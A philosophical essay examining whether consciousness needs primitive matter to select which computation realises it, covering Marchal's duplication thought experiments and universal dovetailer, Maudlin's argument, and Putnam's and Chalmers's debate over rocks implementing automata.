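# Does consciousness need a primitive physical substance to select which computation realises it?

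## What it would mean for matter to select a computation

Computationalism about consciousness is the thesis that performing the right computation is enough for having experience, whatever performs it. It is usually combined with the view that a computation is conscious only if something physical runs it. Infinitely many programs are possible, but almost none ever run. A brain runs one, and a suitable computer might run the same one. On this view, matter selects which computations are conscious from among many that are equally well defined as mathematics. Russell Standish's *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes the same role for matter in an imagined universe too small to run every program. The basic physical stuff of such a universe could affect what anyone observes "by allowing some experiences to be experienced, and not others".

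Two writers independently argued against this picture at almost the same time. Bruno Marchal, a Belgian researcher in logic and computer science, presented his argument in French at a Toulouse conference in 1988. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) published his, which uses an imaginary machine named Olympia, in *Computation and Consciousness* that August. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, wrote that both had shown, roughly speaking, that computationalism and materialism are incompatible, and that they differed over which to keep. Maudlin gave up computationalism, while Marchal kept it and concluded that physics must come from the theory of computing minds, which he calls the reversal.

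### Three questions behind one word

"Select" can stand for several different questions, and people who argue about Marchal often swap one for another without noticing.

Whether a laptop is running a chess program or a spreadsheet is a question about implementation, the relation a physical system has to an abstract computation when it runs that computation. Anyone who talks about computers needs some answer to this question, including people who think no computer could ever be conscious.

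Even a complete catalogue of the computations that every brain and laptop runs would leave open whether those are the only computations that have experience. The selecting role is an answer to the further question of which mathematically definable computations are conscious.

If matter selects which computation is realised, this also gives a simple reason to expect one experience rather than another. A person about to let go of a pencil expects to see it fall. If several computations continue that person's present state, and the pencil rises in some of them, the expectation is still justified because matter runs only the continuation in which the pencil falls. Anyone who rejects this explanation needs another reason to expect the fall. A theory of which computations are conscious may not provide one, since it could leave open which experience to expect next.

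An exchange on the Everything List, a mailing list where Marchal has defended his views, shows how easily different questions about selection are confused. Marchal asked his critic to explain how matter selects among the computations that exist in arithmetic. John Clark (2016), in *Aristotle the Nitwit*, answered that non-material computations don't exist. Clark then asked how, among non-material computations, the ones that give correct answers are selected. Marchal said this was like asking a man whom a machine has copied to both Washington and Moscow why he finds himself in Washington. But the copying case is a puzzle about expectation, and Clark had asked about correctness. A program that adds incorrectly is as well defined as one that adds correctly, and matter can run either, as Clark pointed out.

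### The terms of the argument

A computation here is what a machine does when it follows a fixed table of rules. Maudlin's example is the Turing machine, an idealised device described by Alan Turing in 1936 that reads and rewrites symbols on a tape. For every internal state and every symbol the machine might meet, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The table sets no particular mechanical task, so it leaves the machine's material almost entirely open. Maudlin contrasts it with a valve lifter in an engine, which can have many shapes and compositions but must transmit enough energy to lift a valve.

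Because the table covers every symbol the machine might read, it includes counterfactuals, which are truths about what the system would have done if its input or state had been different. In Standish's example, program A applies "or" to two registers and program B applies "and". If both registers hold "true", both programs produce "true" and the machine states match. They are still different computations, because if one register had held "true" and the other "false", A would have produced "true" and B "false".

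A universal machine can take a description of any other machine's table and reproduce that machine's behaviour. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory. The Church-Turing thesis justifies the word "universal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the common formulation, which is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is effective, roughly, if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions.

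*The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal, 2023) recounts that the logician Stephen Kleene at first thought he could refute Church's thesis. Suppose a formal system contains every computable function, listed mechanically as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can follow that recipe, so g is computable and must appear in the list, say as fₖ. Then g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which looks like a contradiction. The contradiction disappears because functions in the list can be undefined for some inputs, and g is undefined at k, where its computation never stops. A universal system must therefore include some programs that run forever, and no general method can tell from a program alone whether it will halt on every input. Kleene came to accept the thesis and gave it its name.

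In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) stress that the classic equivalence results concern which functions machines can compute, and that two machines can compute the same function by different methods. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list in order. So a person can accept the Church-Turing thesis and deny that any program is conscious. A computationalist has to decide whether experience depends on the function or on the method. Maudlin thinks the method matters, because a theory based only on input and output would amount to behaviourism.

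To say that A supervenes on B means that A cannot differ unless B does. In Standish's example, speech supervenes on the motion of air because saying "hello" instead of "hi" moves the air differently. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Colin Klein defines computationalism as the view that experience supervenes on computation, so that being the right kind of computer is enough to be conscious.

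Physical supervenience is the thesis that conscious state at a given time differs only if the physical activity occurring at that time differs. Maudlin calls the idea natural and nearly inescapable. Experiences occur at particular times (Sam had a toothache at 12:05), and stimulating a particular area of the brain causes pains or visual experiences at that moment. He concludes from the thesis that placing a wholly inert object near a brain, with no causal contact between them, cannot change what the brain's owner feels, and his argument relies on this conclusion.

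Primitive matter is physical stuff whose existence nothing more basic explains. It is easy to confuse with the observable physical world, which nobody in the debate denies. Clark repeatedly pointed out that textbooks, brains and Intel's chips all consist of matter that obeys the laws of physics. Marchal agreed about the textbooks but called the point irrelevant, since matter can obey physical laws without being primitive. By "materialism" he means the doctrine that postulates a substantial universe, of things obeying laws independent of us, and someone could reject that doctrine while accepting every result in physics.

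### Marchal's three assumptions

Marchal's version of computationalism, which he calls "comp", combines three assumptions. He examines what follows if they are true, without arguing that they are.

The first is that a dying patient would be right to say yes to a doctor who offers to replace their brain with a digital computer. Saying yes means believing that there is a substitution level, a level of description at which a digital replacement of one's parts would leave experience unchanged. Standish lets the patient choose a program built from the brain's synaptic weights, failing that an emulation of every atom, and failing that a quantum-mechanical simulation of the particles. Accepting any of these counts as saying yes. Marchal uses a book to illustrate why the level matters. Replacing chapter 4 of Proust with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* damages the contents, but replacing the text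 letter by letter, in the same order, changes nothing. According to Marchal, nobody can know for certain which level is correct, so the patient is making a bet.

This assumption is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't require neurons to be the right level, or even the skull to be the right boundary. The "brain" could in principle include the whole galaxy. Marchal notes that even a brain that worked as a quantum computer would not be a counterexample, since a classical machine can emulate a quantum one. But the assumption is also stronger than it sounds, because it implies that experience survives as well as behaviour. A sceptic can grant that a computer would simulate the patient perfectly and still refuse the operation.

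Marchal next assumes the Church-Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that all universal digital machines can emulate each other exactly, apart from speed. If so, the doctor's choice of computer makes no difference.

The remaining assumption is arithmetical realism, the thesis that statements about whole numbers are true or false independently of minds and of any physical universe. Marchal's examples include the statements that 1 + 1 = 2, that there is no largest prime, and that some digital machine will stop. The last example matters most here because it brings computations into arithmetic. Arithmetical realism is a fairly modest claim about truth. Marchal distinguishes it from the much stronger Pythagorean claim, which he does not assume, that only numbers exist and everything else derives from them.

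### A run coded as a number

Take a program that starts with 2, subtracts 1 at each step and halts when it reaches 0. Its complete run is the sequence 2, 1, 0. Kurt Gödel, in his work on the incompleteness of arithmetic, packed sequences like this into single numbers by using the entries as exponents of successive primes. Zero spoils the simplest version, since any prime to the power 0 is 1 and drops out of the product. The sequences 2, 1 and 2, 1, 0 would both come out as 2² × 3¹ = 12. LibreTexts' *How to Code a Sequence of Numbers* gives a simple repair, which is to add 1 to every entry first. The exponents become 3, 2, 1, and the code is

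2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 8 × 9 × 5 = 360.

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so anyone can recover the run by factoring 360, reading off the exponents and subtracting 1 from each.

A number n codes a complete run of this program if it passes four checks. It must be a product of powers of the first few primes, with none skipped. The exponent of 2 must be 3, because the run starts at 2. Each later exponent must be one less than the exponent before it. The last exponent must be 1, because the run ends at 0. The checks take a finite amount of routine arithmetic. The number 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5¹ passes. The number 72 = 2³ × 3² fails because it codes 2, 1, which is an unfinished run, and 600 = 2³ × 3¹ × 5² fails because its exponents do not go down by one each time. "This program halts" can therefore be restated as "there is a number that passes the checks", which is true because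 360 passes.

The same method works for larger programs, though the numbers are larger. A snapshot of a machine's state and memory is a finite list, so a number can code it, and another number can code the whole series of snapshots. *URM Computations and their Arithmetization*, a text on idealised machines with numbered registers, sets out the general relation, called the Kleene predicate, which holds when the number y codes a terminating computation of machine M on input x. Marchal's arithmetical sentences have the same form, "there exists n such that P(n)", where a machine can check whether P(n) holds. Even a weak set of axioms proves every true sentence of this kind, because a proof only has to give the number and carry out the check. If a program never halts, a number can code any finite part of its run but not the whole run.

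Given arithmetical realism, then, the coded run exists whether or not anyone builds the machine. Whether a coded run is a run is a separate question, since no time passes between the exponents of 360 and none of them brings about the next. What 360 codes also depends on a convention. Under the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, which does not add the 1, it codes 3, 2, 1 instead. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses a general charge of this sort from Lerchner, who calls it the "abstraction fallacy" to treat abstract computational descriptions as if they were intrinsic physical processes.

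Clark objected that nobody can observe a computation that exists in arithmetic but not in physics, and Marchal answered that by this standard prime numbers do not exist either. That reply seems inadequate, since one can believe in prime numbers and still doubt that any of them computes. A defender of Marchal could give a better reply by appealing to the rule instead of the number that records a single run. Without the requirement about the starting value, the remaining checks describe the countdown from any start; 75,600 = 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7¹ records the countdown from 3. So arithmetic contains what the program would have done as well as what it did, and changing the coding convention does not change those facts. Arithmetic lacks physical causation, however, and the dispute is about whether a computation needs it.

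Current definitions of computationalism do not settle whether consciousness needs a primitive physical substance to select which computation realises it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) places conscious states at the level of an abstract or virtual machine, leaving out hardware details. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) requires an organisation that a physical system has independently of anyone's interpretation.

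There are three main answers to the question of which computations are conscious. The first is that matter selects them, in the sense that a computation of the right kind has experience only if a physical system implements it. Clark holds this view bluntly, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* defends a related but more careful one. Marchal's answer is that experience belongs to computations as they exist in arithmetic, so nothing physical selects among them, and the appearance of matter itself needs explaining. The third answer is that computation is not enough, and that a conscious system needs something no program guarantees, such as the biological causal powers of a brain. Maudlin's conclusion belongs with this third answer, but he does not base it on a prejudice about materials. He writes that he cannot think of one reason to give weight to the intuition that windmills and old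 beer cans could never be conscious.

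## Copied minds and the program that runs every program

Marchal argues for his answer in eight steps. In the first seven, he grants a believer in matter that there is a concrete physical universe, that the machines in it work, and that the doctor has guessed the substitution level correctly. Each step changes one thing about how a person gets from one moment to the next, and Marchal asks whether the person should expect anything different. He tries to do without a universe of the right kind only in the eighth step, his argument from a filmed brain.

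### Teleportation, delay and duplication

In step one, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller, destroys the body and sends the description to Helsinki by radio or post. A second machine rebuilds the traveller from local organic material. Anyone who said yes to the doctor should expect to survive the trip, because the doctor's method also replaced the parts and kept only their organisation. The step mostly restates that assumption, but it adds a way of describing survival. The person who steps out in Helsinki has all the old beliefs plus a new one, that the journey worked, and Marchal calls this larger set a consistent extension of the original set.

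In step two, the Helsinki machine stores the description for a year before it rebuilds the traveller, who can't detect the delay because the booth has no windows. Marchal uses this case to separate two points of view. The third-person view is whatever an outside observer would write down. The first-person view is whatever the traveller writes in a diary that the scanner destroys and the second machine rebuilds along with its owner. Only the observer's notes include the year's gap. These definitions are thin, but nobody needs a theory of consciousness to apply them.

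In step three the scanner sends the description to Washington and Moscow at once, and a machine in each city rebuilds the traveller. Marchal relies on a modest assumption about locality, that two computers far enough apart don't interfere with each other. So a traveller who would survive being sent to either city alone survives in both. Afterwards one diary contains only "Washington" and the other only "Moscow". An observer who knows the set-up can predict this, but the traveller in Brussels can't name a city that both diaries will confirm. The process is deterministic, yet someone about to be copied cannot predict which copy's experience they will have, which Marchal calls first-person indeterminacy.

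Suppose everyone who steps out of a booth repeats the experiment until each has gone through ten duplications. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 people with 1,024 different diaries. Exactly five Washingtons appear in 252 of the diaries, because there are 252 ways to choose five places out of ten. Another 210 have four and 210 have six, so 672, about 66 per cent, have between four and six. One diary has Washington all ten times, and its owner might reasonably suspect that the machine always sends people to Washington. With more duplications, such diaries become a smaller share of the total. After a hundred, about 96 per cent of the diaries have between 40 and 60 Washingtons.

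### What a probability of one half could mean

Marchal thinks it reasonable to give each city a probability of one half, because swapping the cities would make no difference the traveller could notice. He writes that the number simplifies the presentation and that some other measure of belief might serve as well. But the later steps need some way to weight the outcomes, and it isn't obvious what the weights would measure.

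The chance of finding oneself in Washington could be a frequency. Most of the 1,024 people have diaries with roughly equal numbers of the two cities, so most of them would have found one half a good guide. But this count gives every diary the same weight, which is close to what is in dispute. Someone who believed the chance was 0.9 would agree that the same 1,024 people exist, but would give the all-Washington diary a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and divide the rest among the other 1,023.

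Betting does a little better. Before the duplication, the traveller can buy a ticket that pays one dollar in Washington and nothing in Moscow. At a price of 40 cents, the Washington copy ends up 60 cents ahead and the Moscow copy 40 cents behind. At 50 cents the gain equals the loss, so 50 cents is the fair price for a traveller who cares equally about both copies. A traveller who cared more about the Washington copy could pay more without being wrong about any fact. Marchal adds that a crowd can go through the machine together. Everyone who arrives in Washington then sees the same result, so they can compare what they see and settle bets, and the uncertainty looks to them like ordinary public chance. An observer who stays in Brussels still sees nothing uncertain.

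Physics doesn't supply the missing number either. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), the physicists Jones and Müller describe a woman named Freya whom a machine copies into a blue room and a green room. Classical physics can describe both copies completely, but it has only a variable for each copy and none for "the colour Freya will see". Any value for her private probability of seeing green is consistent with everything an outsider could measure. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the related point that nothing in the laws of physics singles out one chunk of matter as you, or even gives a probability distribution over the candidates.

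One reaction is that there is nothing to be uncertain about, since there is one person now and there will be two later. McQueen and Müller (2026) describe this reaction in *Realism about the external world*, a joint work by a realist and an idealist. The idealist side rejects it because a person facing the machine would badly want an answer, and the question would be sensible. Another reaction is to adopt a rule such as the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, under which people should divide their confidence equally among all the copies they might be, for all they can tell. With two cities, that gives one half for each.

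Jones and Müller use a coin toss to show a problem with Elga's rule. A machine first copies Freya and her colleague Wigner into many laboratories, say 1,000, and someone in each laboratory tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine turns that laboratory's Freya into 99 Freyas. If it lands tails, the machine leaves her alone. It makes no more copies of Wigner in either case. About 500 Freyas then wake up after tails and about 49,500 after heads, so each Freya who follows Elga's rule should give tails a probability of 1 per cent. Telling her in advance which laboratory she is in seems irrelevant, so she should give the same answer when there is only one laboratory. Wigner, who is in that laboratory and has the same information, gives tails a probability of 50 per cent. Jones and Müller prove that one cannot keep all three of Elga's rule, the irrelevance of the laboratory number, and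 the principle that people with the same theory and the same information can adopt each other's predictions.

Marchal can probably accept this result. On his account, people share the same odds only if they go through the machine together, and Wigner didn't go through with the extra Freyas. But Marchal must then also accept that a fair coin needn't look fair to someone who will be multiplied if it lands a certain way, and everyone is in Freya's position in step seven.

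### Unequal delays, originals and simulations

Step four combines the delay with the duplication. The Washington machine rebuilds the traveller at once, and the Moscow machine does so later. Marchal argues that since no traveller can notice a delay, whatever weights were right for simultaneous rebuilding are right here too. He doesn't claim that the right weight is one half.

In step five, the scanner in Brussels reads the traveller without destroying anything, and a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal argues that, for the traveller, staying in Brussels is equivalent to being destroyed and rebuilt there with no delay. The case is then a duplication with unequal delays, so anyone who accepted a probability of one half for Washington should accept the same for Amsterdam. He admits that this is counterintuitive, since most people would say that the traveller stayed in Brussels and only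 had a very detailed picture taken. If the traveller enters the scanner certain of staying in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam will know that this certainty was a mistake but will never convince the one in Brussels.

Someone can say yes to the doctor and still resist here. Suppose a person survives as whichever later person has the best claim, and a copy has the best claim only when the original is gone. Then the patient survives the operation and the traveller survives the trip to Helsinki, but someone scanned without harm stays in Brussels. Marchal could reply, from his assumption about locality, that whether the person in Amsterdam is a survivor shouldn't depend on what a machine did or didn't do to a body in another city. Jones and Müller report a similar complaint from the philosopher Bishop, that crowding ought not to affect who is identical with whom. The complaint is reasonable, but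 locality also has an odd consequence, which Marchal accepts. If an accident too far away to affect someone's body rebuilt their present state exactly, they would have to take it into account when predicting what they will experience next.

Step six moves the rebuilding into a computer, which simulates the traveller and enough of Washington or Moscow to be convincing. This is the old argument that one can't tell waking from dreaming, with video games in place of dreams. A better simulation fools the traveller for longer, but Marchal needs it to work only for the moment when the traveller looks around and takes a prediction to be confirmed. He concludes that the weights don't depend on whether the rebuilding is physical or virtual. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal combines the results of these steps in what he calls the general invariance lemma, according to which the weighting of outcomes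 doesn't depend on where or when each rebuilding happens, or on whether it is real or virtual.

The reasoning behind the lemma has a gap, because a feature that nobody can notice may still affect the odds. If a biased coin decides which of two rooms a sleeper wakes up in, the bias changes the odds of each room even though the sleeper can't detect it by looking at the walls. Marchal could reply that a coin toss has one outcome, which the bias helps to explain, whereas both outcomes of a duplication occur, so a bias has nothing to act on. That seems right, but it is an equally strong objection to giving each outcome a probability of one half. The lemma is better treated as a further assumption that the weights, if there are any, depend only on what could make a difference to the experiences themselves. A materialist who thinks a living brain should count for more than a simulated one will reject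 that assumption.

### The universal dovetailer

In the earlier steps, someone had to build each copying machine. In step seven, a single program called the universal dovetailer does all the copying. It generates every possible program and runs them all on every possible input. Marchal compares it to the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that contains every book, but says that if computationalism is true, the dovetailer also produces every reader and their dreams.

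A program that runs every program can't run them one after another, because once it reached one that never halts, the later ones would never start. Nor can it remove such programs in advance. If a checking program could identify every run that never halts, one could set Kleene's function g to 0 wherever it was undefined, which would bring back the contradiction that leaving g undefined had avoided.

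The solution is to alternate. In each round the dovetailer starts one new program and advances every unfinished program by one step. With three programs, the schedule begins like this:

| Round | Program A (halts after 2 steps) | Program B (never halts) | Program C (halts after 3 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | not started | not started |
| 2 | step 2, halts | step 1 | not started |
| 3 | finished | step 2 | step 1 |
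| 4 | finished | step 3 | step 2 |
| 5 | finished | step 4 | step 3, halts |

Program C finishes in round 5, even though program B never finishes. The full dovetailer starts a fourth program in round 4, a fifth in round 5 and so on. Its list has a separate entry for each combination of program and input. Step s of program k comes in round k + s − 1, so the dovetailer reaches every step of every program after a finite number of steps. For example, it runs the thousandth step of the thousandth program in round 1,999, by which time it has taken at most 1,999,000 steps.

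If minds are computations, the dovetailer reaches the exact state a given person is in now infinitely many times, because adding any number of useless instructions to a program gives a new program that does the same work. Standish points out that there are also infinitely many programs that match a person's history up to the present and differ afterwards.

Suppose the universe is big enough and lasts long enough for a dovetailer to run forever, and that one is running somewhere in it. A person in an ordinary room is about to let go of a pencil. The dovetailer also produces copies of that person, and by step five the original has no privilege over them. It makes no difference that the dovetailer may take billions of years to reach the same state (step four) or that the copies are virtual (step six). So what the person should expect next depends on all the computations that pass through their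 present state, and on how much each one weighs. In some of them, Marchal notes, the pencil rises and turns into a flying pig or a white rabbit with a watch. The law of gravity may accurately describe the pencil in the room, but the room is only one of the places from which the person's experience might continue. If people can rely on pencils to fall, the explanation has to come from the weights. Marchal concludes that physics becomes the search for those weights.

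The choice of hardware doesn't matter either. Standish imagines the dovetailer running on the gears of Babbage's analytical engine, or on pebbles that an infinitely patient child moves around by fixed rules. By the Church-Turing thesis, the same computations occur each time, so nobody inside them could find out which device was running them, a barrier he calls a "Turing curtain". Matter still runs the dovetailer, but a device that runs every program doesn't select any of them. A large but finite universe would give nearly the same result, though Standish allows that its limits might show up as a slight departure from the weights of the full dovetailer.

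### Clark's objection and theories of personal identity

Clark, the critic who asked how non-material computations select correct answers, objects to a step before the dovetailer is introduced. In 2016 he told Marchal that they could make no progress until Marchal repaired his "blunder" in step three. Clark argued that "you" refers to one person before the duplication, but two people have an equal claim to it afterwards, so the question "Which city will you see?" isn't about anyone in particular. If the question is about the copy in Washington or the copy in Moscow, the answer is obvious. Marchal replied that Clark was confusing the first-person view with the third-person view. In his view, listing both copies describes the event from outside, while the traveller wants to know what it will be like from inside.

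Marchal also gave Clark an example involving coffee. If both booths serve coffee, the traveller can be certain of getting some, and Clark agreed that this holds whatever "you" refers to. By the same reasoning, Marchal said, the traveller can be certain of seeing exactly one city. This seems correct. A traveller who writes "Washington" in the diary beforehand will be wrong in one copy of it, and one who writes "both at once" will be wrong in both. Only "one or the other" is correct in both copies. This is true under any theory of what "you" refers to, so step three is not a blunder.

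But Clark has a point about the traveller's ignorance. People who can't predict something are usually missing a fact, and the traveller may not be missing any. Even Standish, who accepts Marchal's conclusion, writes that an omniscient god couldn't know what you will experience next, and then calls the question ill-posed because it asks which of the future yous is the real one. Jones and Müller describe a variant that is a problem for Marchal's use of diaries. The two Freyas go back to sleep, and a machine erases their memories of what they saw and merges them into one woman. "I was in the green room" now has no clear truth value, even for her, and no diary survives to settle it.

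Whether there is anything to be ignorant of depends partly on what a person is. David Lewis, in Jones and Müller's summary, took a person to be an entire life extended through time, and he allowed two people to share their early stages. On that view there were already two travellers in Brussels, and it seems that each could sensibly wonder which one they were. Theodore Sider identifies a person with a momentary stage, which can have two future counterparts. "I will see Washington" and "I will see Moscow" then both seem to be true, which leaves nothing to wonder about. Derek Parfit held that the question of identity may have no answer in such cases, and that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which both copies have.

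"One half" would have its most literal meaning if a soul jumped into one of the two bodies. In McQueen and Müller, the realist side raises this possibility as a problem for the idealist, since the jump would apparently leave the other body uninhabited and nobody could tell which body that was. A computationalist can't accept this possibility, because both bodies run the right computation and so both are conscious.

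Other people will refuse to enter the machine. If survival requires a continuous living body, the scanner killed the traveller in Brussels, and the people in Washington and Moscow are new people with misleading memories. This view is consistent with the general thesis that the right computation is enough for experience, since the new people would be conscious without being the traveller. Marchal's patient, who says yes to the doctor, accepts both that thesis and the further claim that the patient will survive.

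Rejecting survival, however, weakens step seven less than step three. A running dovetailer produces conscious states indistinguishable from one's own, so one can ask which of them one already is, and this question doesn't presuppose that anybody survives copying. Cosmologists face a version of the same problem. A Boltzmann brain is matter that by chance takes the exact form of a human brain, complete with false memories, and in some cosmological models such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. As McQueen and Müller explain, people who divide their confidence equally among the observers they might be should then conclude that they are probably Boltzmann brains, which undermines the memories and physics that led them to that conclusion. If most computations through a person's present state lead to white rabbits, the dovetailer creates the same difficulty.

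### From two copies to infinitely many

Two copies can each get a weight of one half, but equal weights are impossible for an endless list of copies. The weights should add up to one, but their total is infinite if each copy gets the same positive weight and zero if each gets zero. Jones and Müller therefore say that the principle of indifference must fail in the infinite case.

Frequencies don't help much, because with infinitely many copies they depend on the order in which the copies are listed. Suppose there are infinitely many copies in Washington and infinitely many in Moscow. If the list alternates between the cities, half the copies are in Washington. If it has two from Washington for every one from Moscow, two thirds are, even though both lists include every copy. Marchal can't use the definite order in which the dovetailer runs its programs to choose between lists, because he made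 delays irrelevant in step four, and an order of execution is just a pattern of delays.

The copies needn't be exact, either. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller asks what a person should expect if a machine makes infinitely many copies of them, each very slightly different from the one before, so that the copies drift ever further from the original. Giving every copy an equal chance looks hopeless, and so does choosing a point after which copies stop counting. The dovetailer constantly produces such series, since it runs programs that differ from one's own by every possible amount.

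Marchal suggests that finite computations carry no weight and that the weights belong to complete, endless histories. Even an infinite list couldn't hold all of these histories, but the dovetailer can still generate them piece by piece. Marchal illustrates this with numbers written in binary. The dovetailer produces 0.0 and 0.1, then 0.00, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11, then the next eight, so that every beginning of every infinite sequence of digits appears somewhere in the output. He concedes that it is hard to say when two histories should count as the same one. The negative part of step seven is therefore better supported than the positive part. If the dovetailer runs and the invariance lemma holds, ordinary physical law can't justify the expectation that the pencil will fall, but it doesn't follow that some set of weights can justify it.

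### A universe too small to run it

Step seven depends on a universe that runs the dovetailer. Marchal calls a universe robust if it could run the whole program. Standish relaxes this to a universe that could run enough of it to produce every experience a human being might have in a lifetime, which would still take an immense amount of computation. A programmer can write a dovetailer and start it on a laptop, but the laptop will complete only a short initial portion.

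If the dovetailer starts programs in order of length, a program 1,000 bits long has up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, others ahead of it. A computer that started a billion billion programs every second would need around 10²⁸³ seconds to reach it, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text. A program that short might conceivably encode some simple physical laws and let brains evolve from them, but Jones and Müller use an estimate of 10¹⁵ bits to store a single simulated brain.

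A materialist can therefore accept the first six steps and deny that the universe is robust, as Marchal acknowledges. If the universe is too small, no dovetailer reaches the state of the person with the pencil, so it can't interfere with ordinary predictions. Matter then selects the conscious computations and again gives the person a reason to expect the pencil to fall. The same would be true if the universe were large enough for a dovetailer but didn't contain one.

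Marchal thinks one could call the move "ad hoc and disgraceful", but he grants that it is logically open. The criticism seems fair only against someone who adopts a small universe to avoid his conclusion. Clark has a reason unrelated to the dovetailer, which is that physicists have never shown anybody an infinite number of anything. Standish connects a non-robust universe with ultrafinitism, the view that there is a largest number, because such a universe would compute only finitely many numbers in its whole history. But the largest number ever computed needn't be the largest number there is. One can hold that arithmetic is infinite and matter isn't, and so accept Marchal's arithmetical realism while still avoiding his conclusion.

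The escape is harder to combine with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Standish counts such a universe as robust even if it is finite, because every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it without anyone running a dovetailer.

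## What makes a physical system run one computation rather than another

Supposing that the universe is small avoids Marchal's conclusion only if it is a physical fact that matter runs some programs and not others. If a stone runs every program in the same sense that a laptop runs its own, then matter runs every program even in a small universe, and it can't select which computations are conscious.

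### A rock that runs any program

The simple mapping account is the least demanding theory of what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces it to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. A mapping is a rule that assigns a state of an abstract machine to each relevant physical state. On this account, a physical system runs the machine if the assigned states follow one another as the machine's state-transition table requires.

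In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that almost anything meets this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers restates it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. Suppose one has two states, A and B, takes no input and alternates between them. Now consider a rock. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam argues that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ be the set of exact states the rock passes through in one minute, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₄. Because no state repeats, these sets don't overlap. If "in s₁ or s₃" counts as A and "in s₂ or s₄" counts as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does.

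| Minute | The rock's exact state is in | Machine that alternates | Machine that goes from C to D and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | A | C |
| 2 | s₂ | B | D |
| 3 | s₃ | A | D |
| 4 | s₄ | B | D |

The last column describes the same rock during the same four minutes running a different machine. With more intervals, the method works for any finite automaton that takes no input. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle gives the example of a wall that he says is running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same form as the program.

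Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "in s₁ or s₃" isn't a genuine state of a rock, because he thinks nobody has an adequate objective test for genuine states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objects that people can construct these mappings only after the fact. To find WordStar in a wall, someone must first work out what WordStar does and then assign the results to moments in the wall's history, so that person does the computing and the wall supplies only a series of distinct moments.

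### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's own objection is that the rock lacks the right counterfactuals. The table specifies what the machine does whenever it is in state A, but Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state outside all four sets. A machine's table may also contain states that don't come up in a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

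Chalmers himself shows that requiring counterfactuals is not enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that we want the system to implement a machine in which A and B alternate, and which would go to D and stay there if it ever started in C. With the dial at 1, we count the clock's successive states as A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, we count them as C, D, D, D and so on. The dial is in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D, as the machine's table requires. If the clock never runs out of new states, every counterfactual holds. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, and he thinks most physical systems contain both, since even marks on a rock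 can serve as a dial.

He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor. Input allows branching, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. One machine might output 0 for any number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the second, because each possible history of inputs leaves it in a distinct state that a mapping can label as a stage in the test. By the same reasoning, if minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, provided each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

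### States with parts

Chalmers's repair is to give the states internal parts. A combinatorial-state automaton has a state made up of several components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and its table says how each component's next value depends on the present values of the others and on any input. A physical system implements it under three conditions:

- The system divides into separate physical regions, one for each component, and a mapping assigns a component value to each relevant state of each region. Similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
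- For every combination of values and inputs in the table, being in a matching physical state reliably causes the system to enter a state that matches the next combination, and to produce the right output.
- This holds for combinations that never come up as well as for those that do.

Suppose a machine has two components, each 0 or 1, and each takes the other's value at every step. If it starts at (0, 1), it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Putnam found the same alternation in the rock, but the requirements for running this machine's computation are much stricter. The rock would need two regions whose states can vary independently, and those regions would have to stay at (0, 0) or (1, 1) if they had started there. Each of the four combinations could lead to any of the four, so only one of 4⁴ = 256 possible transition tables is correct.

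The requirements for implementing a computation grow very quickly with the number of components. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), Chalmers considers 1,000 components with ten possible values each. The state-transition table then has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, each of which specifies one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. The probability that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy every entry is below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). Trying many different mappings doesn't help much in finding the program in a wall. Each additional physical state gives the mapmaker one more label to choose, but that state must also behave correctly in combination with every state of the other 999 components.

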